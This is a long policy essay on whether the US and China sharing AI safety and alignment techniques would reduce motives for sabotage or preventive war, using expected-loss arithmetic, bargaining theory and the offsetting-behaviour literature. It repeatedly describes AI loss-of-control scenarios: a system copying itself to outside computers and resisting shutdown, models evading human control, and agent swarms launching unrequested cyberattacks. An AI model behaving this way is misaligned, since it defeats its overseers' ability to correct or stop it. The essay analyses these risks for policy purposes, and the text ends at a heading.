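# Sharing AI safety techniques with rival states to reduce the motive for preventive action

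## The proposal to share safety techniques and the premises it rests on

The United States and China build the world's most advanced AI systems. Each has reason to worry about the other's systems, partly because developers could lose control of one and the damage could cross borders. A state that expects this may try to stop its rival's work by sabotage or force. One proposed remedy is for the state with better methods of controlling AI to share them with its rival, or for both to exchange methods, so that each has less to fear from the other's mistakes.

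The idea draws on the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. It was in Washington's interest for the Soviet Union to keep control of its warheads, and several of the proposals below are based on the premise that it may also be in Washington's interest for China to keep control of its AI.

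### Terms

A *safety technique* is any method for making an AI system less likely to cause serious harm, including methods of training, testing, monitoring and security. Anomaly detection, for example, uses a program to monitor a running AI system and raise an alarm when the system's behaviour looks hazardous.

An *alignment technique* is a safety technique that shapes an AI system's aims so that it does what its developers intend. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and further training makes higher-rated outputs more likely. Guarding a model's files against theft is a safety technique but not an alignment technique, because it reduces the chance of harm without changing the model's aims. "Sharing AI safety" can mean sharing either kind of technique.

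*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. For example, a system might copy itself onto outside computers and keep improving itself while its developers try and fail to shut it down.

*Preventive action* is sabotage, attack or coercion meant to stop a danger that may arise later. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it started up, because it might one day produce material for weapons. Pre-emption, by contrast, responds to an attack that a state believes is imminent.

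A state may fear that a rival will lose control of its AI (*fear of escape*), or that the rival will keep control and use its AI to gain lasting power over others (*fear of domination*). The proposal to share safety techniques responds to fear of escape. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) drew a similar distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* between the "control problem", how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the "political problem", how to get the people whom AI empowers to use it for the common good.

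### The forms that sharing can take

Open publication gives a method to everyone at once, including rivals, and much alignment research is already shared this way. Anthony De Luca-Baratta notes in The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* that most of the discussion takes place in scientific journals, so solutions to safety problems tend to be neither classified nor proprietary. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo would have developers publish much more. His "Plan A", the subject of *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is a verified US-China deal under which developers publish what goes on in their frontier training data centres, including architectures and training methods as well as alignment techniques. Data centres that serve customers would stay private, but Plan A does not try to separate safety knowledge from capability knowledge. It relies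 instead on a companion rule against using automated AI research to accelerate progress rapidly, which Kokotajlo expects would delay superintelligence until around 2040.

A state that hands over documents or code can choose who receives them and what to leave out. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) attributes the PAL transfer partly to this control over what is shared. Early PALs were simple enough that the United States could explain them without compromising sensitive weapons information.

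An exchange of engineers transfers *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people pick up by working together and that documents do not fully capture. It is probably also the hardest form of sharing to confine to one subject. Microsoft founded a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there under Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced deep learning worldwide. Bucknall and colleagues cite the laboratory as the most prominent AI example of American ventures that also boosted China's technology industry.

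In joint testing, people from both sides examine the same system, or run the same tests on their own systems and compare results. The American and British AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that study the safety of advanced models, have done joint testing as allies. Rivals might prefer to share tests without giving each other access to their models.

Under an agreed protocol, both sides commit to a procedure, such as a set of evaluations that every developer completes before releasing a model, and each side carries it out on its own territory. An incident warning requires even less, since one side only tells the other that a system has failed, and perhaps how. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* supports such a proposal from Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution. Chan wants the US and Chinese governments to open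 official channels on AI risks, develop nonbinding guidelines and share limited information about misuse and safety incidents.

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation differently from this list. They call it coordination when parties acknowledge common views or pursue common goals independently and in parallel, and collaboration when parties pursue a goal jointly. An agreed protocol that each state applies at home is coordination, while joint testing and exchanges of engineers are collaboration. These joint activities bring each side's people, and possibly its software, into contact with the other's.

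### Who proposes what

Bostrom's 2017 paper is an early statement of the case for openness about safety, but he was troubled by openness about algorithms and source code. If laboratories all have the same algorithms, they differ in little besides computing power and data, and the race becomes closer. The leader in a close race cannot pause to finish its safety work or adopt a safety measure that makes its system much slower. If a control method takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is ready, for example, a team that does the work might lose its lead to a less careful developer.

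Sharing safety techniques openly, Bostrom wrote, "seems unambiguously good", provided that it does not lead developers to disclose much else. He also argued that developers can deceive themselves more easily about safety than about performance, because they get plenty of objective feedback on what their system can do and less on whether it is safe. Outside researchers may therefore do more good in safety work than in performance work.

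In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created to advise on AI and national security, included a narrower version of the idea in its official advice. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, recommended that the Departments of Defense and Energy fund research on features that would make autonomous weapons harder to misuse. These would include standard ways to stop unauthorised people from operating a weapon or altering key parameters to change what it does. The United States could then, if appropriate, share these methods with Russia and China to prevent the spread of certain autonomous weapons or the loss of control over them.

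In an endnote to that recommendation, the commissioners mentioned PALs but said they did not know whether AI had an equivalent. Such a technology, they wrote, would have to reduce the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation by an AI system without also significantly increasing the system's military performance. If someone developed one, the government would have to consider cooperation case by case. The commissioners were writing about weapons, but later proposals extend the idea to general-purpose AI models, where "performance" covers far more than fighting.

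A device that met the endnote's condition would be, in effect, a permissive action link for AI. A government can want a rival to have such a device and still withhold chips and algorithms from it, so wanting one does not conflict with export controls. The commission made recommendations on export controls as well as on AI safety. Jason Matheny, an NSCAI commissioner and the founding director of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, discussed both sets of recommendations in a podcast interview in August 2020, according to CSET's *Eye on AI* (2020).

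De Luca-Baratta proposes a more permanent arrangement, modeled on the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which the United States and the Soviet Union founded in 1972 to link scientists across the two blocs. The two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the first strategic arms agreement that year, but American forces were still fighting Soviet-aligned North Vietnam, so the founders did not wait for good relations. The full proposal is an International AI Safety Institute with American and Chinese funding and leading researchers from around the world. In a weaker version, each government would fund safety research at home, and the researchers would meet at an annual conference and cooperate informally. The National Interest article responds to the worry about espionage by pointing out that some officials feared theft at IIASA too, but the institute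 did only non-secret research and theft never became a major problem.

Writing for Chinese readers in the newspaper *China Daily*, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, proposed that the United States and China cooperate on technical safety. According to ITIF's summary, he argues that they can do this without common laws or aligned regulations. They could do joint research, report incidents and carry out red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Castro is concerned about models that help design biological threats or automate cyberattacks.

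The most developed recent version of the proposal is Matt Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), written after the Beijing summit in May of that year. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and the two keep enough contact to learn from each other. Sheehan particularly values sharing ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. If that proves too sensitive, officials can discuss broad approaches to testing instead. The United States could also learn from China, which has years of experience with mandatory registration and testing of models, and whose laboratories may produce future breakthroughs in safety. Sheehan rejects any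 deal in which China offers safety in exchange for looser American controls on chip exports, on the grounds that a government that works on safety only as a concession will not do it properly.

In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, Mark MacCarthy similarly recommends that the official talks begin with an exchange of information about AI risks and how to assess and mitigate them, with no expectation of an agreement at that stage.

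Other writers have tried to sort topics by how much sharing them would give away. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) lists topics for Track II dialogues, which are meetings of scientists, scholars or former officials who do not represent their governments. Most of the topics concern governance: how companies assess risk before release, what regulators have learned, and which "red lines" no developer should cross. The list also includes some technical methods that Guest and Williams expect would add little to a system's capabilities. These are anomaly detection, methods for keeping several AI systems safe when they interact, and methods for keeping a system from seeking excessive influence. Guest and Williams would also share technical details of tests for capabilities that could help a misaligned system evade oversight.

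Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperating in four areas of technical research. They judged two areas especially suitable for cooperation: shared protocols, and mechanisms for *verification*, which means checking a claim about an AI system or its development without relying on the claimant's word. They left the specific benefits of cooperation in each area for later work, so their ranking mainly reflects how safe it is to share the research rather than how useful.

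RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is one of the more cautious proposals. It accepts the PAL reasoning that the United States may again want, for its own sake, to keep a competitor safer. But it recommends that talks avoid core technical matters and instead cover risk management, incident reporting, the capability thresholds that call for more concern, and the practicalities of running a safety institute. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND published required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea.

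### The case for sharing nothing

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that some people consider cooperation on AI an unacceptable risk to national security. These people would refuse even this much, and they have a serious case.

Much of what makes an AI system safer also makes it more useful, or teaches developers something they can use to make it more useful. RAND gives the example of RLHF, which can train a model to respect values Americans support but can train it equally well in the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. Greater reliability may also encourage military use, because a general who would never field an unpredictable system may field a controllable one. RAND likens safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which might let Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". China could become a more formidable competitor, or put AI that is somewhat safer but still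 unreliable into military roles where a failure might start a crisis. Taking more risk because a protective measure has made each risky step safer is called *offsetting behaviour*. If the effect is large enough, the country that shares the technique ends up less secure than before, even though the technique works as promised.

Advocates of sharing argue that China's researchers will find most of these methods on their own before long. RAND grants that there is truth in this, but argues that a lead of even months could matter a great deal if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. Bostrom's analysis of tight races lets opponents of sharing defend such a lead on safety grounds alone, because a leader needs a margin in order to pause, test and accept slower but safer designs. Anything that narrows this margin, including sharing a safety technique that also improves capabilities, leaves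 the leader less room for caution.

The meetings themselves also carry risks. Guest and Williams call one of them "unintended capabilities disclosure": participants find it hard to discuss research without hinting at what their country can and cannot do. A rival could use the hints to target weak points, or could act more boldly because it is more certain of what it faces. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built software.

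Finally, the proposal faces political obstacles. Guest and Williams note a complaint among US policymakers that Washington has to make concessions to Beijing merely to have a dialogue. Helen Toner, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, doubts that the groundwork exists for a productive dialogue. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Toner said that governments agree on very little about what human-level AI is, whether it could come soon or whether it poses major risks, and that they can hardly negotiate solutions without a common view of the problem. There is suspicion on the Chinese side too. A column in Jewish World Review in September 2026 described the task as persuading Chinese officials "that AI safety is not another name for holding China back".

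Those who favour contact do not deny most of this, but they disagree about what happens without it. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing of the other side's testing and safeguards will assume that it has none and is racing recklessly. RAND adds that a government that refuses all engagement now may be unable to start when it wants to. Earlier contact between experts helped make cooperation on PALs possible with the Soviet Union, and the lack of such contact hindered it with China and Pakistan.

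### The argument in five premises

Most of the proposals above assume only that an AI accident in one country could harm another, so each state has an interest in the other's safety. The claim that sharing would also reduce the motive for preventive action is stronger, and can be set out in five premises. The first four lead step by step from a shared technique to a weaker motive, and the argument needs all of them. The fifth compares this benefit with the downsides of sharing.

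1. Fear of escape is a reason for preventive action. An interest in a rival's safety does not by itself lead to sabotage. This premise adds that a state may fear a rival's loss of control enough to consider stopping the rival's work by force, and that the fear contributes something to the decision beyond the ordinary motives of competition.

2. A safer rival weakens that reason. The state that might attack has to believe that the danger has fallen, and the belief has to change what it does. NSCAI reasoned in a similar way about nuclear command. NSCAI held that countries with confidence that others are not building risky automated launch systems would have less incentive to build their own. The premise carries that logic over from building to attacking. It concerns fear of escape only, and a state moved by fear of domination may see the matter quite differently.

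3. Shared techniques make the rival safer. A method has to work on the rival's systems, in the hands of the rival's engineers, in whatever form it crosses the border. Bostrom raised the possibility that some necessary part of a control method depends on the particular system, so that developers can invent or install it only once the rest of that system is highly developed. The more control turns out to be like that, the less a general description will transfer.

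4. The rival uses the techniques, and others can see that it does. These are two conditions, and a state could meet one without the other. A rival that installs every safeguard in secret is safer but looks no safer from abroad. In 2021 NSCAI considered arms control for AI-enabled weapons technically unverifiable, and suggested research into weapons that keep authenticated records of their operation, which inspectors could spot-check. Sheehan would settle for less. American officials cannot take a Chinese assurance on trust, but in the course of a long conversation it often becomes clear whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk and worked on safeguards against it.

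5. The capability given away costs less than the safety gained. *Capability spillover* is a gain in what a rival's AI can do that comes from sharing a safety technique. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. The two percentages have no common unit, however. What a 2 percent gain in capability costs the giver depends on how close the race is and on what the rival would do with the gain, and what a 25 percent gain in safety is worth depends on how likely a loss of control was to begin with.

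## Whether a safer rival gives less reason for preventive action

A state can fear both that a rival will lose control of its AI and that the rival will end up with a powerful AI that follows its orders. Better methods of control make the first outcome less likely and the second more likely. Whether other states then feel safer depends on which outcome they fear more, and by how much.

### Adding up the two fears

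Suppose a state is deciding whether to stop a rival's AI project by force. Let *e* be the chance, in that state's view, that the rival will lose control of its AI, and *L* the loss to the state if this happens. Let *k* be the chance that a rival in control uses its AI to dominate others, and *D* the loss to the state if it does. The expected loss that prevention would avert is

*eL* + (1 − *e*)*kD*

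The first term represents fear of escape and the second represents fear of domination. A state gains from preventive action if their total is greater than what it would lose by acting, including losses from any retaliation.

When a shared technique lowers *e*, the rival becomes less likely to lose control, which would do the state harm *L*, and more likely to keep control, which would do it harm *kD* on average. If *L* is greater than *kD*, the total expected harm falls by the drop in *e* multiplied by (*L* − *kD*). If *kD* is greater, the total rises, and the technique gives the state more reason to attack even though it works as intended.

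Two illustrations with invented numbers show both results. In each, prevention costs 40 units and the technique lowers *e* from 0.20 to 0.05.

In Illustration A, the rival might or might not seek to dominate. *L* is 100, *k* is 0.5 and *D* is 60, so *kD* is 30. Before sharing, the total is 0.20 × 100 + 0.80 × 30 = 44, and prevention is just worthwhile. After sharing, the total is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 30 = 33.5, and prevention is no longer worthwhile, which is the result advocates of sharing hope for.

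In Illustration B, the state expects the rival to dominate if it can. *L* is still 100, but *k* is 0.9 and *D* is 120, so *kD* is 108. The total rises only slightly, from 106.4 to 107.6, and prevention was already the better choice by a wide margin. Still, the state has slightly more reason to attack even though the chance of a catastrophic accident has fallen by three quarters.

The motive may also weaken but remain strong enough to act on. Suppose *D* in Illustration A is 100 instead of 60. Then *kD* is 50, still well below *L*, and sharing lowers the total from 60 to 52.5, but prevention is still the better choice. That would be true even if *e* fell to zero, because the danger of domination alone is 50. Sharing can change the decision only when the danger of domination alone is smaller than the cost of prevention and the two dangers together are larger than that cost.

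Since *k* cannot exceed 1, the condition that *L* is greater than *kD* fails only for a state that considers domination by the rival worse than a loss of control. Anyone who equates loss of control with human extinction would find that ranking hard to believe. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) regard loss of control as the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon, and extinction as its likely consequence. But a government may expect something milder, closer to a large industrial accident. Some of the damage would also fall on the rival, which makes *L* smaller for the state watching from abroad. Such a government could well consider losing its independence worse.

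The other side of the inequality is a product of several uncertain factors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the case in which other states fear the United States. An adversary might doubt any of three claims: that AI can give any state a "decisive strategic advantage", that the United States is on course to gain one, and that Washington would use it to threaten the adversary's survival, which the paper calls "trampling". A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A state that gives the first claim a probability of 0.8, and each of the others 0.8 if the previous one holds, arrives at a *k* of only about 0.51. *D* would then have to be nearly twice *L* before a safer rival became more frightening.

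For a government that takes loss of control seriously, *L* is probably greater than *kD*, which makes a safer rival somewhat less alarming. The condition on cost is harder to meet.

This assumes that *k* stays constant while *e* falls. That may overstate the benefit of sharing, because offsetting behaviour could raise *k*. In Illustration A, a rise in *k* from 0.5 to 0.62 would be enough to make preventive action worthwhile again after sharing.

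### Whose belief, and what the sum leaves out

Throughout, *e* is the chance of escape as believed by the state that might attack. If the rival adopts a technique and the true chance falls to 0.05, but the other state still believes it is 0.20, the total in Illustration A stays at 44 and preventive action is still worthwhile. A state may also become less worried because of a technique that does not work. How governments form beliefs about a rival's safeguards is a separate problem.

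Some governments may start with a belief *e* close to zero. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence or experience of it. They add that this complacency may lead states to underestimate the danger of rogue AI, but may also make preventive war less likely. With *e* at 0.01, the total in Illustration A is 30.7 and the state has no reason to attack. Anyone who wants that state to care about control techniques must first persuade it that control can fail. If this persuasion raises *e* to 0.20, it creates the motive that the techniques are supposed to remove, and the techniques must then bring *e* back below about 0.14.

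The calculation also favours prevention because it rests on the assumptions that an attack is certain to succeed and that its cost is known. An attack with only an even chance of success averts half of the expected loss. In Illustration A that is 22, well below the cost of 40, so the state would hold back even without any sharing. In Illustration B it is about 53, which still exceeds the cost. A failed attack could make matters worse, because a rival that expects another one may hurry and skip tests. No government could reliably estimate the cost of sabotage between two nuclear powers, which might lead only to a diplomatic protest or might start a war.

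The sum also leaves out time. Destroying a data centre mainly delays a project rather than ending it, so a state that chooses prevention may have to act again a few years later. On the whole, these omissions make preventive action look more attractive than it would be. They do not affect the comparison between *L* and *kD* unless a technique changes one of the omitted quantities.

### Preventive war as a commitment problem

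War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some bargain should exist that leaves both better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational states might still fail to reach one. One reason is private information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has an incentive to misrepresent them. Another is that states cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain once circumstances change, because no higher authority will enforce it. Fearon attributed preventive war between rational states to this commitment problem rather than to the rival's growth itself. If a rising state could make a binding promise never to exploit its future strength, a declining state would have no need to fight it now.

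Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the danger of preventive war comes from large, rapid shifts in power. In an invented example, two states dispute something worth 1 in total, a tenth of which comes this year and the rest in later years. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.6 this year, but 0.3 from next year on. War destroys a tenth of the value, and the winner takes what is left.

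Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state can demand 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of all later value, because it could expect that much from a war. That leaves the declining state with at most 0.37 of the later value. Even if the rising state gives it all of this year's value, waiting is worth only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.37, or about 0.43, so the declining state attacks.

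Yet a permanent split of 0.55 for the declining state and 0.45 for the rising state would have suited both, since the rising state can expect only 0.36 from a war this year. The rising state, though, will have no reason to honour the split next year, and both sides know it. If the declining state's chance of victory were to fall only from 0.6 to 0.55, waiting would be worth about 0.64 to it and there would be no war.

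Advanced AI might bring the sort of shift that Powell describes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that private information and especially the commitment problem create a significant risk of war. Patell and Guest identify two features of the AI case that make promises harder to believe. The first is the size of the shift. The penalty for breaking a promise may look heavy to a state today but trivial once AI has made that state enormously rich and powerful. The second is that intentions change, because leaders leave office and those who stay may want different things once dominance is achievable.

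If a state instead fears that a rival's AI will escape control, it does not have to trust the rival's promises about what it will want in ten years, because the rival does not want its AI to escape either. The risk depends on whether the rival knows how to keep control and whether it makes the effort. Sharing a technique has a chance of working here because it can directly provide some of the knowledge. A smaller commitment problem remains, since the rival may promise careful testing and then drop it when the race gets closer.

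Powell also describes a separate cause of war, in which a state may prefer to fight because the long-term cost of deterring an attack is higher than the expected cost of eliminating the threat. Constantly monitoring a rival's unreliable AI and defending against its accidents could impose a similar burden. A safety technique would reduce that burden, so sharing it may do more good in this respect than the simple sum suggests.

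In the theory of preventive action, the usual attacker is a state that expects to fall behind. If the United States leads in AI, that state is China, and the AI it has reason to fear is American. Giving American control methods to China makes Chinese AI safer and so weakens an American motive for attack. It weakens China's motive only so far as Chinese officials also learn that American developers can control their own systems. An exchange of methods or open publication would reduce China's motive more than a one-way transfer. Even so, it would address China's fear of an American accident while leaving its fear of American power roughly unchanged or slightly greater.

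Better information may not calm a fear of domination. In Powell's reading of the 1930s, Britain and France made concessions while they were unsure how much Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to concede, which made it more willing to fight. Scientific contact might show a government that its rival is careful about accidents but also much closer to a decisive lead than the government had thought.

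Lowering *k* requires other measures. Patell and Guest propose a strategy of restraint, in which the United States would show that it does not intend to threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it the means. It could make public commitments that it would suffer for breaking, or take steps that make it unable to trample other countries. They concede that such promises would probably not reassure an adversary that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. An adversary that was less sure of this would need much less persuasion.

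Restraint and safety sharing could support each other. If restraint lowered *k* in Illustration B from 0.9 to 0.25, *kD* would fall from 108 to 30, and the same safety technique would then be enough to make prevention no longer worthwhile, as in Illustration A. Alignment techniques might also contribute to restraint. Patell and Guest list the option of writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification that governs a model's behaviour, but this would achieve little unless developers could make the model follow it. Rendall and colleagues, however, expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests.

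### The threat of mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a world in which states respond to the commitment problem with sabotage. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage deters such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The rivals' measures could escalate from espionage and covert tampering to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres.

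According to the argument, a state whose rival approaches superintelligence faces a threat to its survival whether the rival loses control of the system or keeps it. In the notation above, *k* is close to 1 and *D* is about as large as *L*, so the total hardly depends on *e*. If *L* and *D* are both 100 and *k* is 1, the total is 100 whether the rival is careless or careful. If this is right, sharing safety techniques should leave the motive for sabotage almost unchanged.

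Critics doubt that the threat would work. This deterrence requires each state to see how close its rivals are to superintelligence, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford says the case for MAIM starts from the claim that whoever develops superintelligence first can use it to build still stronger systems, improve its cyber capabilities and dominate the world. Without that claim, *k* is no longer close to 1.

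Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also object to the proposal in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and describe the threat of sabotage as unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the bid for total dominance is the coercive act. Their defence of sabotage therefore applies equally to a project whose makers fully control their AI.

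Barnett and Scher consider a similar scenario and worry about its stability. States would have to be able to monitor and sabotage each other's projects. Security would therefore need to be strong enough to keep AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival governments to get in. They rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control as medium.

A rival that adopts better security methods shared by another state becomes harder to sabotage. This could discourage an attack by making it less likely to work, without reducing either fear. It could also tempt a determined state to strike before the new defences are in place, or to use missiles instead of malware.

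In a MAIM world, fear of sabotage restrains development, so anything that removed the motive for sabotage would also remove the restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race (2026)* presents a game-theoretic model in which the key variable is the harm from losing control. States race to build superintelligence when they judge that harm to be low, but a moratorium can be in each state's own interest when they judge it to be high enough. A technique that makes loss of control seem less likely lowers the expected harm, so it might tip states from a moratorium back into a race even as it reduces their motive to attack a rival.

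Other researchers prefer to reduce what a state stands to lose by coming second. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) write that states would race all-out because they expect the first to build human-level AI to gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. They recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. These measures lower *k* and *D*, which safety techniques mostly do not affect.

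### Which fear moves governments

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, expressed both fears in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Most of the essay's opening concerns loss of control. Amodei wants developers to slow down because AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He warns that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a large *L*, but a government might prefer it to defeat by a rival.

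Amodei's passage on China describes two dangers, misaligned AI and military domination. Amodei writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will run alignment risks, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they will be in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore accepts a slowdown by American companies only up to the size of their lead. If China had excellent alignment techniques, the first danger would disappear but the second would remain. Anthropic had taken a similar position in May 2026, writing that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in developing and deploying AI.

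Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, quotes the passage and objects that Amodei asserts the danger of domination more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard argues that a benchmark lead would first have to become a specific military advantage that works outside the laboratory, survives countermeasures, reaches large scale and lasts beyond the next model release. This is an argument for a lower *k*. Bauschard adds that the lead Amodei wants could look to Beijing like a closing window, which would put China in the position of the declining state in Powell's theory.

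Amodei runs a company. The evidence on governments consists mainly of public remarks, and the statements cited here are all about which country gets ahead. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has apparently gone further and said that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world, judging by Amodei, who says he agrees with him.

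Chinese officials talk about American power in much the same way. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". China has also accused Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly. Earlier, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite.

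Fear of accidents appears in official statements too, usually in milder terms. On 20 September 2026 Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University as saying that the proposal acknowledges shared vulnerabilities and does not require strategic trust first. A few days before Bessent's remarks, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, had said the need for cooperation on AI was growing. These statements support talks and warnings, but none of them presents a rival's possible loss of control as grounds for sabotage.

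This evidence is thin. Officials tailor their public statements to an audience, and a government considering sabotage would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Talk of winning may reflect commercial rivalry more than fear for national survival. In the 2023 expert survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, but the survey did not cover the officials who would order an attack. Of the two fears, fear of domination is much easier to find in the public record.

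Neither fear may be enough to start a war. Patell and Guest note that writers differ dramatically on how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a group of RAND researchers at the low end. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and they consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop the rival instead. They still think a state might risk nuclear war to deny a rival a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also turn the existing dispute over Taiwan into a war, because Taiwan makes much of the world's advanced chips.

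The precedents that Rendall and colleagues cite for preventive war support the claim that a state might attack because it fears a rival's growing power. The argument for sharing safety techniques also assumes that a government would attack because it expected its rival to have an accident. The support for that assumption is still mostly reasoning about what a frightened state would do.

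## Whether better safety methods lead rivals to take more risk

A rival that receives a better safety method can go on working as before and have fewer accidents, or it can attempt things it had been avoiding. Economists call the second response "offsetting behaviour" or "risk compensation". They have argued since the 1970s about how much car drivers respond to safety improvements by taking more risks, and more recently a few theorists have included this behaviour in models of technology races.

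### How much drivers offset

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be 20 percent higher without such devices. But in *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that offsets to these safety gains were "virtually complete" and that regulation had not reduced highway deaths. Some car occupants survived who would otherwise have died, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers who felt safer drove less carefully. Peltzman also accounted for the safety that buyers would have wanted without any law. Similarly,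 a rival that was about to invent a safety method anyway gains little from receiving it.

Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited studies in which seat belts and the required designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no sign of offsetting. For cars, then, partial offsetting is a better guess than complete offsetting.

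A driver who speeds up because of a seat belt arrives sooner, but pedestrians bear part of the added risk, however large or small it is. A country exposed to a rival's AI accidents is in the pedestrians' position. If better safety methods lead the rival to take more risk, that country could end up worse off even if the rival considers itself better off.

A rival can offset the benefit of a safety method by taking risky steps more often. Suppose it plans ten such steps, such as releases of new models, and each has a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident. The expected number of accidents is 0.2. A shared method halves the risk per step to 1 percent. If the rival still takes ten steps, the expected number falls to 0.1. If it takes 15, the number is 0.15, a quarter lower than at the start. If it takes 20, the number is 0.2 again, and with more than 20 it is higher than it was without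 the method. Expected harm could also rise with fewer steps if each one involved a more powerful system and a bigger accident.

Sharing can still serve its purpose if rivals offset part of the safety gain by taking more risk. In Illustration A above, a technique lowered the chance of escape from 0.20 to 0.05, and preventive action stopped being worthwhile once the chance fell below about 0.14. Added risk-taking could therefore cancel about three fifths of the technique's benefit, and the state would still have no reason to attack.

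### One developer with no rival

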